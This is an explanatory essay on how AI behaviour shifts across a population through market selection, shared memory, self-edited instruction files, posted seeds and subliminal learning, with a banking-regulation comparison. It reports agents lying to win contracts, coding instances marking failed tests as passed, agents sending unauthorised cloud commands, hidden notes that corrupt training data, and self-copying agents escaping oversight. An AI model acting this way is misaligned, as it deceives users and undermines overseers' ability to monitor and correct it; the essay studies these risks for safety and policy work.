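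El and Zou's headline figures are relative. For example, the 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen is a rise of about 3 percentage points. Dishonesty also doesn't fully explain the models' wins, since Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by about 40% with almost no gain in persuasiveness. In a check, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of comparisons.

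*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that change themselves. Two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 invented scenarios. Each had a private profile with its true abilities and costs, which the client couldn't see. After a session, the agent reflected on what happened and rewrote its instructions, while its weights stayed frozen. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor who could see the private profiles and count the lies.

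With no instructions about deception, GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before rewriting its instructions and 48% afterwards. The share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. For Qwen3-Max, wins rose from 8% to 44% and deceptive turns from 52% to 68%. The other four models changed in the same direction.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no strategies spread through a population. Deception was also common before any revision, when every model told at least one lie in at least 84% of its sessions. The revision had its largest effect on how often the agents won.

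Agents steered towards honesty could also win contracts. With this steering, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and made deceptive claims in only about 40% of its turns, but it made more false claims per session than agents without the steering. What agents learned from honest steering also transferred less well. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won 67% of contracts after honest steering, compared with 100% after steering towards deception.

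In both experiments, the person choosing couldn't check what they were told. A real buyer who receives a plastic watch case can return it and leave a bad review, and a real client stops hiring a contractor who lies. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out long-term reputation, which is one of the main reasons honest businesses survive.

### When competition helps users

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They imagine a doctor choosing among medical assistants made by drug companies. Each assistant promotes patients' recovery but also favours its own company's drugs. None is trustworthy alone, but on average their biases cancel out, leaving the doctor's own goals.

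Their main assumption generalises this. Let u be the user's utility, meaning how good each outcome is for her on a scale from 0 to 1, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be the utilities of the AI providers. Some weighted average of the providers' utilities must match the user's for every outcome, apart from a constant c and an error of at most ε:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

In one version of the model, the user tests all the assistants and then picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that once no provider can gain by changing its assistant, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned one. The proof is short:

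1. Suppose she does worse than that. Any provider could then win her over by offering a perfectly aligned assistant.
2. No provider does so, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one she would reach with perfect alignment.
3. The weighted average of the providers' utilities must then favour the current outcome too.
4. But that average matches her own utility to within ε, so the current outcome can't be more than 2ε worse for her, which contradicts the first step.

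Experiments also tested whether the assumption is realistic. Rewording one prompt produced 100 imperfect AI judges, whose ratings were then weighted and combined to match a target set of ratings as closely as possible. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best combination had 52% less error than the best single judge. On films, where the target was the average rating by real people, it had 71% to 75% less error. A plain average of the judges did poorly. In simulated markets with up to six providers, going from one provider to two gave the user a significant gain in most cases.

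These error figures don't describe a customer's experience, since a customer who picks one assistant doesn't get a weighted combination of a hundred. They show only that the assumption can hold when the judges err in different directions. Real models often err in the same direction. If every drug company's assistant also encouraged doctors to prescribe more drugs overall, no weighting of the assistants could remove that bias, and competition wouldn't correct it. The theorem doesn't help when all the models share the same values, just as using three prescription checkers doesn't help when all three share a flaw.

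The result also assumes that the user knows how well each assistant would serve her. It therefore doesn't contradict the findings of El and Zou and of Ying and colleagues, whose audiences and clients had to rely on what the AI told them. Competition tends to improve what customers can judge, but it may do nothing to reduce harms they can't see or harms to other people, such as a false post that damages an election.

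### Concentrated and competitive markets

In a concentrated market, users have few systems to move between, which limits selection, but a change within one system can shift the overall average more. If one assistant handles 90% of use and an update makes it 10 points more flattering, the average rises by 9 points. With ten assistants of equal size, the same update to one raises the average by 1 point. Reviewers have fewer systems to check in a concentrated market, but a mistake in a single review does far more harm.

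A competitive market limits the damage from one company's mistake, but it may also give every company a reason to make the same mistake. Suppose ten companies all notice that customers like praise, and each makes its assistant 5 points more flattering. The average rises by 5 points, but no company gains market share because the others have made the same change, so the entire rise comes from changes within systems. Market shares would stay stable, so monitoring them would not reveal a race to the bottom.

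| | Concentrated market | Competitive market |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among systems | Weak, because there are few alternatives | Stronger, and good or bad depending on what customers reward |
| Change within systems | One update can reach nearly everyone | One update reaches fewer people, but companies may all change in the same direction |

Making it easier to switch assistants, for example through a rule that lets customers take their chat history to a competitor, helps people leave one that has become worse, but it equally helps them leave one that has become less flattering. Public test results such as Gray Swan's tracker would make either kind of market work better, because customers could see a fault before it harms them. Companies choosing a coding agent have good reason to avoid one that cheats, so letting them compare cheating rates is likely to lower the average rate. People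 who enjoy flattery may not avoid an assistant with a high flattery score.

### How fast selection works

In a market with two systems, the ratio of their shares changes by a constant factor each round if their relative growth stays the same. The number of rounds a system needs to get from one share to another is therefore

ln(final ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ ln(1 + s)

where s is its growth advantage per round. The table shows how long a system that starts with 5% of use would take to reach half.

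| Growth advantage per round | Rounds to go from 5% to 50% of use |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 10% | 31 |
| 39% (C's advantage over A in the fleet of three) | 9 |

The length of a round depends on how often customers reconsider their choice. If they do so every month, a system with a 10% advantage takes about two and a half years to reach half of all use. If they sign yearly contracts, it takes three decades, and both systems will have been replaced long before then. Selection is also slow to start, so a harmful system's growth is hardest to notice while the system is still small. With that 10% advantage, a system gains about 0.1 percentage points per round when it has 1% of use, but 2.4 points when it has half.

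These figures are for systems that already exist, whereas much of the disagreement between Boudry and the PNAS trio is about how new traits would arise. Boudry thinks natural selection in the wild could give AI systems a drive for self-preservation, but only after millions of rounds. The trio reply, in effect, that AI doesn't have to wait for random mutations. According to HUN-REN's summary of their argument, an AI system can pass on what it has learned and improve by design. Steels calls the potential speed of this "deeply alarming".

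For ordinary behaviours such as lying to win a contract, the experiments support the trio's claim about speed. GPT-5 rewrote its instructions once, and its share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%. In one round, a competitor with a 10% growth advantage would have gained at most 2.4 percentage points of market share. Most of the shift in behaviour will probably happen inside agents that rewrite their own instructions, before many customers have had time to switch, as with products updated every few hours.

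## Values that pass from one AI instance to another

Suppose one instance of a coding assistant starts marking failed tests as passed and records the shortcut in project notes that forty other instances read. Within a week, all of them may be doing it. Limits on share of use wouldn't be triggered, because no customer has switched products, and the developer hasn't released a new version to review. Memory limits help only if they also cover what an instance reads from other instances.

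A trait can pass between instances through at least four channels.

| Channel | What is copied | What stays fixed | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Notes that several instances read | The weights of every instance | Separate memories, approval of writes, clearing the shared notes |
| Instruction or personality files | The text that makes an agent distinctive | The weights of the model it runs on | Locking the files, cutting off unsupervised copies |
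| Posted text | Prompts, posts and messages | The readers' weights | Warnings in agents' instructions, memory limits, withdrawing a susceptible model |
| Training on another model's outputs | Patterns in that model's answers | The weights of the model that wrote them | Records of who wrote the training data, update review |

### When a trait spreads

Call an instance a carrier if it has the trait and can pass it on. Let b be the number of new carriers that each carrier creates per day while carriers are still rare. Let r be the share of carriers that lose the trait each day, for example because somebody resets them. Each day, the number of carriers is then multiplied by

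1 + b − r

The trait spreads if b is larger than r and dies out if b is smaller. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition in terms of meetings. If a carrier passes the trait on in a fraction p of its meetings, the trait tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents. Here, those meetings must happen before the carrier is reset.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 instances of a research assistant. Each carrier meets two other instances a day and passes the trait on 10% of the time, so b is 0.2. The company clears each instance's notes every ten days on average, so r is 0.1 and the number of carriers grows by 10% a day. One carrier becomes about 17 after a month and about 300 after two. Growth slows as carriers meet more instances that already have the trait, and it stops when half of all instances have it. If carriers flatter people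 50% of the time and non-carriers do so 10% of the time, average flattery will have risen from 10% to 30% by then, but a tester who starts a fresh instance will still measure 10%.

Clearing the notes every four days would raise r to 0.25, and the number of carriers would shrink by 5% a day. A thousand carriers would fall to about 215 in a month. The company could instead keep the ten-day schedule and make 60% of instances immune, which would cut b to 0.08. But a reset has to clear the trait from wherever it is stored. If the company clears each instance's own notes but leaves the trait in a shared file, the instances will pick it up again the next time they read the file.

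While few instances carry a trait, whether it spreads depends partly on chance. With the original numbers, a trait that starts in one instance has roughly a 50% chance of dying out before it takes hold. If it arises separately in ten instances, the chance that it takes hold from at least one of them is about 99.9%.

### Notes that several instances read

Shared memory already exists in a simple form. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of several Claude Code agents that read the same instruction file while working on one task. The paper predicts that later systems will share whole memory banks, and perhaps weight updates.

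Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how a cause spreads through a team of six coding agents that shared a workspace. They instructed one agent to promote the cause and let it only message its teammates. At the end, each agent could write notes for its future self. An AI judge counted an agent as converted only if its notes clearly advocated the cause.

Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread in nearly all the models tested. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Even a harmless cause can ruin a project. One team of Claude Haiku agents put aside its coding task and started writing software to translate sperm whale clicks.

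The causes spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass the message on. This supports dividing large teams into groups with separate notes. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often causes spread this way on their own, because the researchers used an AI model to refine the first agent's instructions over successive rounds, favouring the versions whose cause spread best.

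Requiring a reviewer to approve notes before they are saved could stop an openly stated cause from spreading, since the reviewer would see it. This would work less well against a bad working habit presented as a useful tip. Mao and colleagues found that notes sometimes leave out where a claim came from. An instance reading notes it didn't write may therefore be unable to tell a user's instruction from another agent's opinion.

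### Files that define an agent

Some agents can edit a file that the software inserts into their instructions every time they start. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied such agents meeting in pairs, where each agent lost the conversation after a meeting and kept only its file. The study used messages that asked agents to do something, ranging from planting an advert to deleting files, and to pass the request on.

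Agents that stored the message in their instruction file passed it on in 55% of later meetings. Agents that stored it in an ordinary file did so in 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. Under the growth condition, a message stored in instruction files spreads if a carrier meets about two other agents before its reset, while one stored in ordinary files spreads only if the carrier meets about six. Stopping agents from editing their own instructions would therefore make it much harder for the message to spread, but would also prevent some useful learning.

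A short warning about self-spreading ideas worked even better, making agents almost completely immune even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would get past it. Some warned agents even persuaded carriers to delete the message. Without a warning, susceptibility varied a lot by model, and more capable models weren't always less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused everything, but GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible here as Claude Haiku 4.5.

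An agent could also copy its whole personality to a new machine. Egg Syntax (2026), in *Personality Self-Replicators*, points out that the text files distinguishing one OpenClaw agent from another take up only about 50 KB. The weights of a large model take up around a terabyte, 20 million times as much, and some companies have begun to guard against their theft. The agent doesn't need to copy the weights, because its copy can use the same model over the internet.

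Copying an AI agent is harmless when an owner asks for a second agent and supervises both. The threat is that copies end up running with nobody in charge and pay for themselves through legitimate work or scams. Agents add to their own files over time, so copies would differ, and the versions best at surviving and copying themselves would become common. Egg Syntax presents this as a forecast, not as something already happening, and expects damage more like that of computer viruses than a catastrophe.

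With each instance as a unit in the Price equation, copying that makes one sort of agent more numerous counts as selection, while a shared note that alters existing instances counts as change within them. Both can still happen when the weights are frozen.

Hosting companies, model providers and payment firms could each cut off unsupervised copies. These are population-level measures, though they act on particular agents rather than a whole product. An agent that was cut off could move to another host or an open model, so Egg Syntax recommends preparing before such agents become common. A licence limiting the number of agents would help only if someone could find and count the copies.

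### Text that people and agents post

People can carry text between chatbots that share no memory. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbots that took on mystical personas, often preoccupied with spirals and their own awareness, and users who posted online on the personas' behalf. Some users posted short prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others posted longer descriptions meant to restore a particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time.

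Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. Nearly all came from ChatGPT, probably from GPT-4o. Users often attributed them to its new ability to remember past chats, but OpenAI released that feature on 10 April, after the rise had begun, so Lopez suspects an update from 27 March. The phenomenon waned in August, when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o. If the withdrawal caused this, a population-level safeguard reduced the spread even though the seeds were still online.

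The evidence has serious limits. Lopez read Reddit accounts by hand, found few full transcripts, and had no comparison group. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez mentions 115 recorded cases and guesses the total is between 2,000 and tens of thousands. People who tried a seed and lost interest would rarely appear in such a sample, so we can't use it to estimate how many new cases each case produces, which is the number the growth condition depends on.

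How much copying took place is also unclear. Lopez says the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases. GPT-4o may have produced similar personas for many users because they were all talking to the same weights. If so, the personas would reflect a flaw in one widely used model, with seeds adding some further cases.

Commenters questioned Lopez's claim that most of these personas harm their users, and asked for data. One argued that people may post the texts because they believe they are helping a conscious being in trouble. If so, users' beliefs would help explain why some texts spread and others don't.

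*Persona Parasitology* argues that the text pattern is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could sincerely want peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that spreads in ways that harm its users, so it would be a mistake to judge the persona by how kind it sounds. The essay predicts that different variants will specialise in different ways of spreading, such as long private relationships or public posting. It accepts that the idea will be less plausible if the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026.

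Agents can also read each other's posts directly. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with about 2.6 million registered accounts. The agents barely changed what they wrote in response to votes or replies, and none had a lasting influence over the others. The average content of posts soon stabilized, but individual posts remained varied.

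This suggests that ordinary posts pass on very little. But Li and colleagues measured wording and topics, not behaviour such as cheating or flattery. A trait found in 1,000 accounts would affect only 0.04% of the total and would hardly show in an average. It is also uncertain how much of Moltbook's content the agents produced on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

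Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, where the methods that had produced contagious private messages failed. Agents trusted posts less than messages, and unrelated posts diluted the effect. The researchers achieved only moderate spread, with one model and a hybrid message. For now, a public feed seems to be a weaker channel between agents than direct messages and files they can edit.

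### Training on another model's outputs

A model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. The student often starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

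Researchers still disagree about why this happens. One proposal is that making a word such as "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, because the model's internal calculations for them overlap. Training a student to produce those numbers could then also strengthen its preference for owls. This would help explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model.

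Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The trained model's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when it had the same background instructions as in training, but only 12.9% of the time without any instructions, not far above the 8.9% before training. They also concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to add to them. In their experiments, the preference didn't transfer when they retrained all the weights.

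In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The student named cats 87% of the time with the most restricted LoRA correction, but only 3% of the time with full retraining. Full retraining could also transfer the preference when given far more data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found stronger transfer with more data, in models that process both images and text.

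Feng, Springer and colleagues found that penalizing large changes to a model's weights made the hidden preference transfer more strongly. Keeping a model close to its tested version may therefore not keep it safe. The "drift bounds" that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative mentions might miss such a change if they measured only how far the weights had moved.

Filtering the data is not a reliable safeguard. In a method called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and an AI judge that has been given the teacher's hidden preference removes any answer that seems to reveal it. A student trained on the remaining answers can still pick up the preference, even if it has a different base model from the teacher, although later work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers. Using a teacher from another model family should weaken transfer through numbers but doesn't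 rule it out.

Reviewers of a model update can catch an inherited trait if they check everyday answers as well as asking about the trait directly. In experiments by Feng, Springer and colleagues, many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher model's favourite animal in everyday answers such as short stories. A review that asked only the direct question would have missed the trait. Developers could also record which models generated their training data, so that they know which traits to look for.

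Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, and none shows how much of a commercial model's behaviour comes from its predecessors. But new models have many chances to pick up traits from earlier ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that they train on enormous numbers of answers from earlier models and on what people write about those models online. Once a new release picks up a trait this way, every instance of it has the trait from the first day, and clearing the instances' memories won't remove it.

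A similar effect may not require training. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites work in which hidden cues in prompts spread biases from agent to agent. If that happens in real products, a person reading the notes agents share could miss the bias.

### Mallen's argument about values that seek influence

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that some values are particularly likely to spread because they give an AI a reason to spread them. The argument has four premises:

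1. During use, an instance occasionally adopts a long-term goal that requires influence, even though the model behaved well in testing.
2. Instances can affect later instances, for example through long-term memory.
3. An instance with such a goal has a reason to pass it on, because later instances will then work towards it too.
4. Many goals of this kind are dangerous.

Mallen imagines an AI that objects to how its developer treats AI systems and leaves a hidden note about it for future instances. Later instances add to the concern until one of them secretly corrupts the training data for the next model.

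Testing could easily miss a goal that appears so rarely. If it arose in one session in a million, 10,000 test sessions would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a service with 100 million daily sessions would have about a hundred cases a day. But nobody has shown that such goals arise this way, and Mallen calls the risk speculative. A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. In that episode, a strange trait spread during use, but it isn't evidence of a long-term goal.

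Whether AI instances can affect later ones depends on the product. Teams of agents with shared files clearly can. A chatbot that keeps separate notes for each user could pass a goal to that person's later conversations, but the notes wouldn't carry it to other users' conversations.

An instance with an influence-seeking goal has a reason to pass that goal on, but the next instance also has to accept it. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, harmful causes generally spread less well than harmless ones. Traits can also spread without any instance intending it. For example, a student model can pick up a love of cats from a list of numbers, even when the teacher model isn't trying to teach it anything.

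Some messages also changed as agents passed them along. One began as a manifesto for the superiority of AI and, after several agents, became a routine for waiting until humans supplied a goal. Agents still copied it about as readily as before. Selection had preserved the part that got the message copied, but most of the ambition was gone. Mallen's argument would apply better to an AI that could notice and correct such changes, or present a harmful goal as a harmless one.

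Many influence-seeking goals would plausibly be dangerous in a capable system, but seriously harmful actions were rare in the AI supremacy runs with Gemini 3 Flash. Agents sent an unauthorised command to the cloud service they were running on in one of 20 trials. They more often wrote programs to keep the cause going and discussed shutting out teammates who hadn't joined. The argument about influence-seeking goals is therefore more useful as a warning about future agents that can plan and persuade than as an account of what spreads most easily among current ones.

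Mallen's proposed countermeasures include separate memory banks, regular resets and repeated testing during deployment. Another is to monitor the instances with a copy of the model that has no access to their shared memory. This copy can't pick up a trait from notes it never reads, but it may also lack the context to recognise a bad action. Asking the working instances to report suspicious notes is cheaper, but an instance that has adopted a goal from the notes may not report them. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* warns that monitoring every channel would be extremely expensive and might conflict with privacy and security.

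In the follow-up, Mallen looked at the safety documents five companies had published for recent models. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during use. A key part of its case was that Mythos wasn't good enough at careful, hidden, long-term planning to spread a goal without somebody noticing fairly quickly. Mallen largely agreed, but expected that this would soon stop being true as models improve.

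## What remains uncovered when the two kinds of safeguard are combined

Separate notes and regular resets can keep a trait from spreading between instances. Suppose a regulator stops that spread, refuses a licence to the worst assistant on the market and prevents changes to all the others. The average behaviour of AI in use can still get worse, because people can switch to the worse-behaved of the remaining assistants.

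### A fleet that is both licensed and frozen

In the fleet of three assistants, banning C, the flatterer, lowered the starting average to 13.75%. If the regulator also freezes A and B along with their notes, the average can rise only through movement between the two, and it reaches 14% after one round.

A rise of a quarter of a point is small, but the average keeps rising. If the growth factors stay the same, it reaches 15.0% after five rounds, 16.3% after ten and 18.3% after twenty, and it approaches a ceiling of 20%, which is B's rate. It passes 19%, the unregulated market's starting average, in the 26th round, compared with the second round under licensing without a freeze. The combination therefore delays the rise considerably.

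The regulator could lower the ceiling by refusing B a licence too. Everyone would then depend on A, so any fault in A would affect them all.

A reviewer or licensing authority would miss the rise because assistants A and B haven't changed. To detect it, somebody would have to weight each assistant's test results by its share of use, which neither California's SB 53 nor Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires.

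The example assumes that people drift towards the more flattering assistant, but they may not. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who talked to a chatbot made more sycophantic liked it, if anything, less than the ordinary version. This means only that they didn't want more flattery than they were already getting, not that people dislike flattery. If customers preferred A, the average would instead fall towards A's 10%.

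The models people use can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to values. Fortune (2026) reports that American models fell from about 70% of traffic to about 30% within a year on OpenRouter, a platform where developers choose among many companies' models. Chinese models passed 60%, which the magazine attributes to price and performance. This shift means that use of the other models grew about 15% a month relative to use of the American ones. Many of the models were new that year, so this wasn't purely selection among unchanged systems, and developers on OpenRouter can switch more easily than most people. But whatever values the cheaper models had became more common as those models' use grew.

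### Which safeguard covers which failure

The marks in the table are judgments that depend on how a regulator designs each measure. In this table, a licence involves one test before release, a diversity rule caps market shares and requires different base models, and a system with frozen weights keeps its approved weights permanently.

| Failure | Licensing | Withdrawal | Diversity rules | Easier switching | Frozen weights | Memory limits | Update review |
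|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system that fails its tests enters the market | Stopped | Slowed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Users move to a worse approved system | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Worsened | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| A bad new version replaces a good one | Untouched | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Stopped | Untouched | Slowed |
| Notes change how an assistant behaves | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed | Untouched |
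| A trait spreads between instances | Untouched | Slowed | Slowed | Untouched | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed |
| All systems share a flaw from the start | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed | Untouched | Worsened | Untouched | Untouched |
| Unchanging systems do harm together | Untouched | Slowed | Slowed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Circumstances or human standards change | Untouched | Slowed | Untouched | Slowed | Worsened | Worsened | Worsened |

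Only two failures are marked "Stopped", and both begin at a definite moment, when a developer releases a new system or a new version. The others have no such moment when somebody could refuse permission.

Some entries are better supported than others. Experiments and real incidents back most of the entries on bad versions, notes and spreading traits. The entries on movement between approved systems follow mainly from arithmetic, and the "worsened" entry under easier switching assumes that customers like the fault. The last three rows rest largely on argument.

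### When one safeguard weakens another

Freezing can help the effects of selection accumulate, because every copy of a frozen assistant is exact. If each round of switching raises average flattery by one point, ten rounds with exact copies add ten points. If developers' corrections undid half of the accumulated rise in every round, the rise would never exceed one point. A freeze prevents those corrections along with harmful changes. It also keeps new and worse versions from appearing, which is why the average in the licensed fleet can't pass 20%. Dalla Riva's tiny language models showed selection accumulating over generations, but nobody has compared frozen and unfrozen products in a real market, so for commercial assistants the claim that freezing helps selection accumulate rests only on argument.

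Withdrawing a model forces its users to move to another, and there is evidence that few of them check the replacement. In the software projects that Kim studied, about 93% of the moves off a retired model swapped one model's name for another. Only 8% of the descriptions mentioned a change to the prompts, and 11% of the changes added any line of code that tests the result. Experience didn't seem to make projects move sooner. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the moves came after the shutdown the first time, and the share was also 73% in later retirements.

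The developers of some of these projects had tied their software to one dated version of a model so that its behaviour would stay the same, and the software broke when the company retired that version. Kim found this in only 6 of 118 confirmed moves, but it is a direct conflict between an individual-level safeguard and a population-level one.

The company that makes the replacement has presumably tested it, but not with each customer's old prompts and notes. Similarly, Wu points out that the habits people build up around one model may not carry over to another that does the same job. Kim found that developers rarely record a check, but some may have run tests without mentioning them, and the figures don't measure how often the software's behaviour got worse.

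A central update changes every copy of a hosted assistant at once, so it can introduce or repair a flaw everywhere. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback are good evidence of both. Diversity limits the damage from one bad update, but it also means that a flaw shared by ten companies' assistants needs ten repairs. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that a trick for getting round one laboratory's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any one laboratory's review can respond. A company's updates can neither damage nor repair copies that people have downloaded.

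An order to withdraw a model can make the model harder to repair. The American export controls of June 2026 covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). If the controls had lasted, they might have kept some of the people who could fix Fable 5 from working on it.

Costly review may favour large firms, which was Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan. A review programme that costs $1 million a year takes 0.1% of sales from a company that sells $1 billion of AI services, and 20% from one that sells $5 million. Having fewer users doesn't lower the cost, because detecting a small rise in flattery takes as many test runs for an unpopular assistant as for a popular one. If small companies leave the market, it becomes more concentrated, and each mistake that review misses reaches more people. Mehta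 calls the problem a compliance moat and suggests scaling the requirements to a developer's capabilities, but offers no data on how many firms such costs have driven out.

Strict gates may also push people towards systems they don't cover. The closest thing to a test is Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023, which its data protection authority imposed over privacy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. This is decent evidence that people evade a ban within days, but these users were trying to regain access to the same model rather than find an unlicensed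 one.

When British regulators raised the capital requirements of particular banks, those banks lent less, while branches of foreign banks that the rules didn't cover lent more. *Does Macro-Pru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2012) found that this increase in lending outside the rules offset about a third of the tightening.

Suppose the ban on C leaks at the same rate, so that a third of C's users find an unlicensed assistant that praises weak work 50% of the time, and the rest divide between A and B as before. The average then starts at 16.2% instead of 13.75%. The leak removes nearly half of the improvement, but the ban would do harm only if the unlicensed assistant praised weak work more than about 92% of the time.

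For AI, the evidence is ambiguous. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the June controls to send customers to Chinese open models. But the four most-used models on OpenRouter were already from Chinese companies the week before. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5, and that gap could explain the later growth in Chinese models' use even without the controls.

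### The comparison with banking

Bank regulators also distinguish individual-level from population-level safeguards. Microprudential rules protect individual banks, for example by requiring enough capital to absorb losses, while macroprudential rules protect the financial system as a whole. *The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024) repeats a common comparison of microprudential rules to medicine, which treats patients, and macroprudential rules to public health, which protects populations.

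The 2008 financial crisis showed why the first kind isn't enough. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and just meets a requirement to hold capital worth at least 8% of them. Its assets then lose 2% of their value.

1. The loss comes out of the bank's capital, which falls from $8 billion to $6 billion, or 6.1% of the remaining $98 billion.
2. To get back to 8%, the bank sells $23 billion of assets and repays debt, since 6 is 8% of 75.
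3. Other banks are doing the same, so prices fall further.
4. Every bank loses capital again and has to sell more.

Each sale makes sense for the bank that makes it, but together the sales deepen the crisis. Kress and Zhang call this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is safe for each part is safe for the whole.

AI developers could all pass review by building on the same well-tested base model. Each product would probably be safer, but the market would become a monoculture.

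Kress and Zhang also argue that most of the supposedly macroprudential rules since 2008 are enlarged versions of earlier rules. The international Basel III agreement mainly strengthened existing capital requirements, and the official stress tests check whether each bank would survive a crisis but largely leave out how banks affect one another. Licensing has the same weakness, because the authority examines AI systems one at a time even though its decisions affect which systems make up the population.

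The two kinds of regulator can also want opposite things. According to an essay on the economics site VoxEU, in bad times the regulator of single banks is inclined to punish them, while the regulator of the whole system wants to keep them running. Similarly, if the most popular AI assistant had a serious fault, its reviewer might want it withdrawn immediately, but a regulator of the whole market would first ask which assistant its users would switch to.

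Mehta borrows six mechanisms from Basel III.

| In banking | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Riskier assets require more capital | Riskier models require more testing and independent audits |
| The most important banks face stricter rules | The most important laboratories face stricter rules |
| Requirements rise in a credit boom | Requirements rise when capabilities advance quickly |
| Banks publish standard risk figures | Laboratories publish computing use, test results and incidents |
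| Banks write plans for their own failure | Laboratories plan how to retire or shut down a model |
| Central banks employ technical experts | Regulators employ machine learning experts |

Retirement plans would help with the hurried moves that Kim found, because writing one would reveal which software depends on a model before that model is retired. A coordinator would also look for patterns across laboratories, such as an attack that works on systems at two of them.

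To set the amount of testing, Mehta proposes three scores. One combines the hours that testers have spent attacking a model, weighted by their independence and access. With the sample weights, 1,000 hours from independent testers who can only send the model questions count as 200. Another measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The remaining score estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

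effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how widely it is used. A and R range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry.

The reach factor is the most useful part for dealing with selection, because it would tighten the rules for a system as its use grew. If we measure reach by share of use, C in the original fleet starts with an R of 20/50, or 0.40. After one round, with C at 25% of use and A at 45%, R is 25/45, or 0.56. C's score has risen by 39% even though nobody has altered C. An ordinary licence has no equivalent. But Mehta's plan covers only the systems that laboratories use internally and leaves released products for a possible later phase, so it wouldn't currently apply to C.

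The comparison with banking fails in several ways, most of which Mehta acknowledges. No one can add up an AI system's safety the way accountants audit a bank's capital, and no one continuously reprices a laboratory's risk the way creditors reprice a bank's. AI capabilities change in weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can also lend to the whole system in an emergency, but no institution can supply good behaviour in the same way if a misaligned system spreads.

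A shortage of data is another problem, and banking hasn't solved it either. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) note in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that a typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis in about one year out of 43, and that each crisis differs from the last in important ways. Rules also change behaviour, so the warning signs from one crisis may be useless in the next. A regulator of AI values would start with even fewer cases. It might also fail to recognise a crisis, because a slow rise in flattery is less visible than a queue outside a bank.

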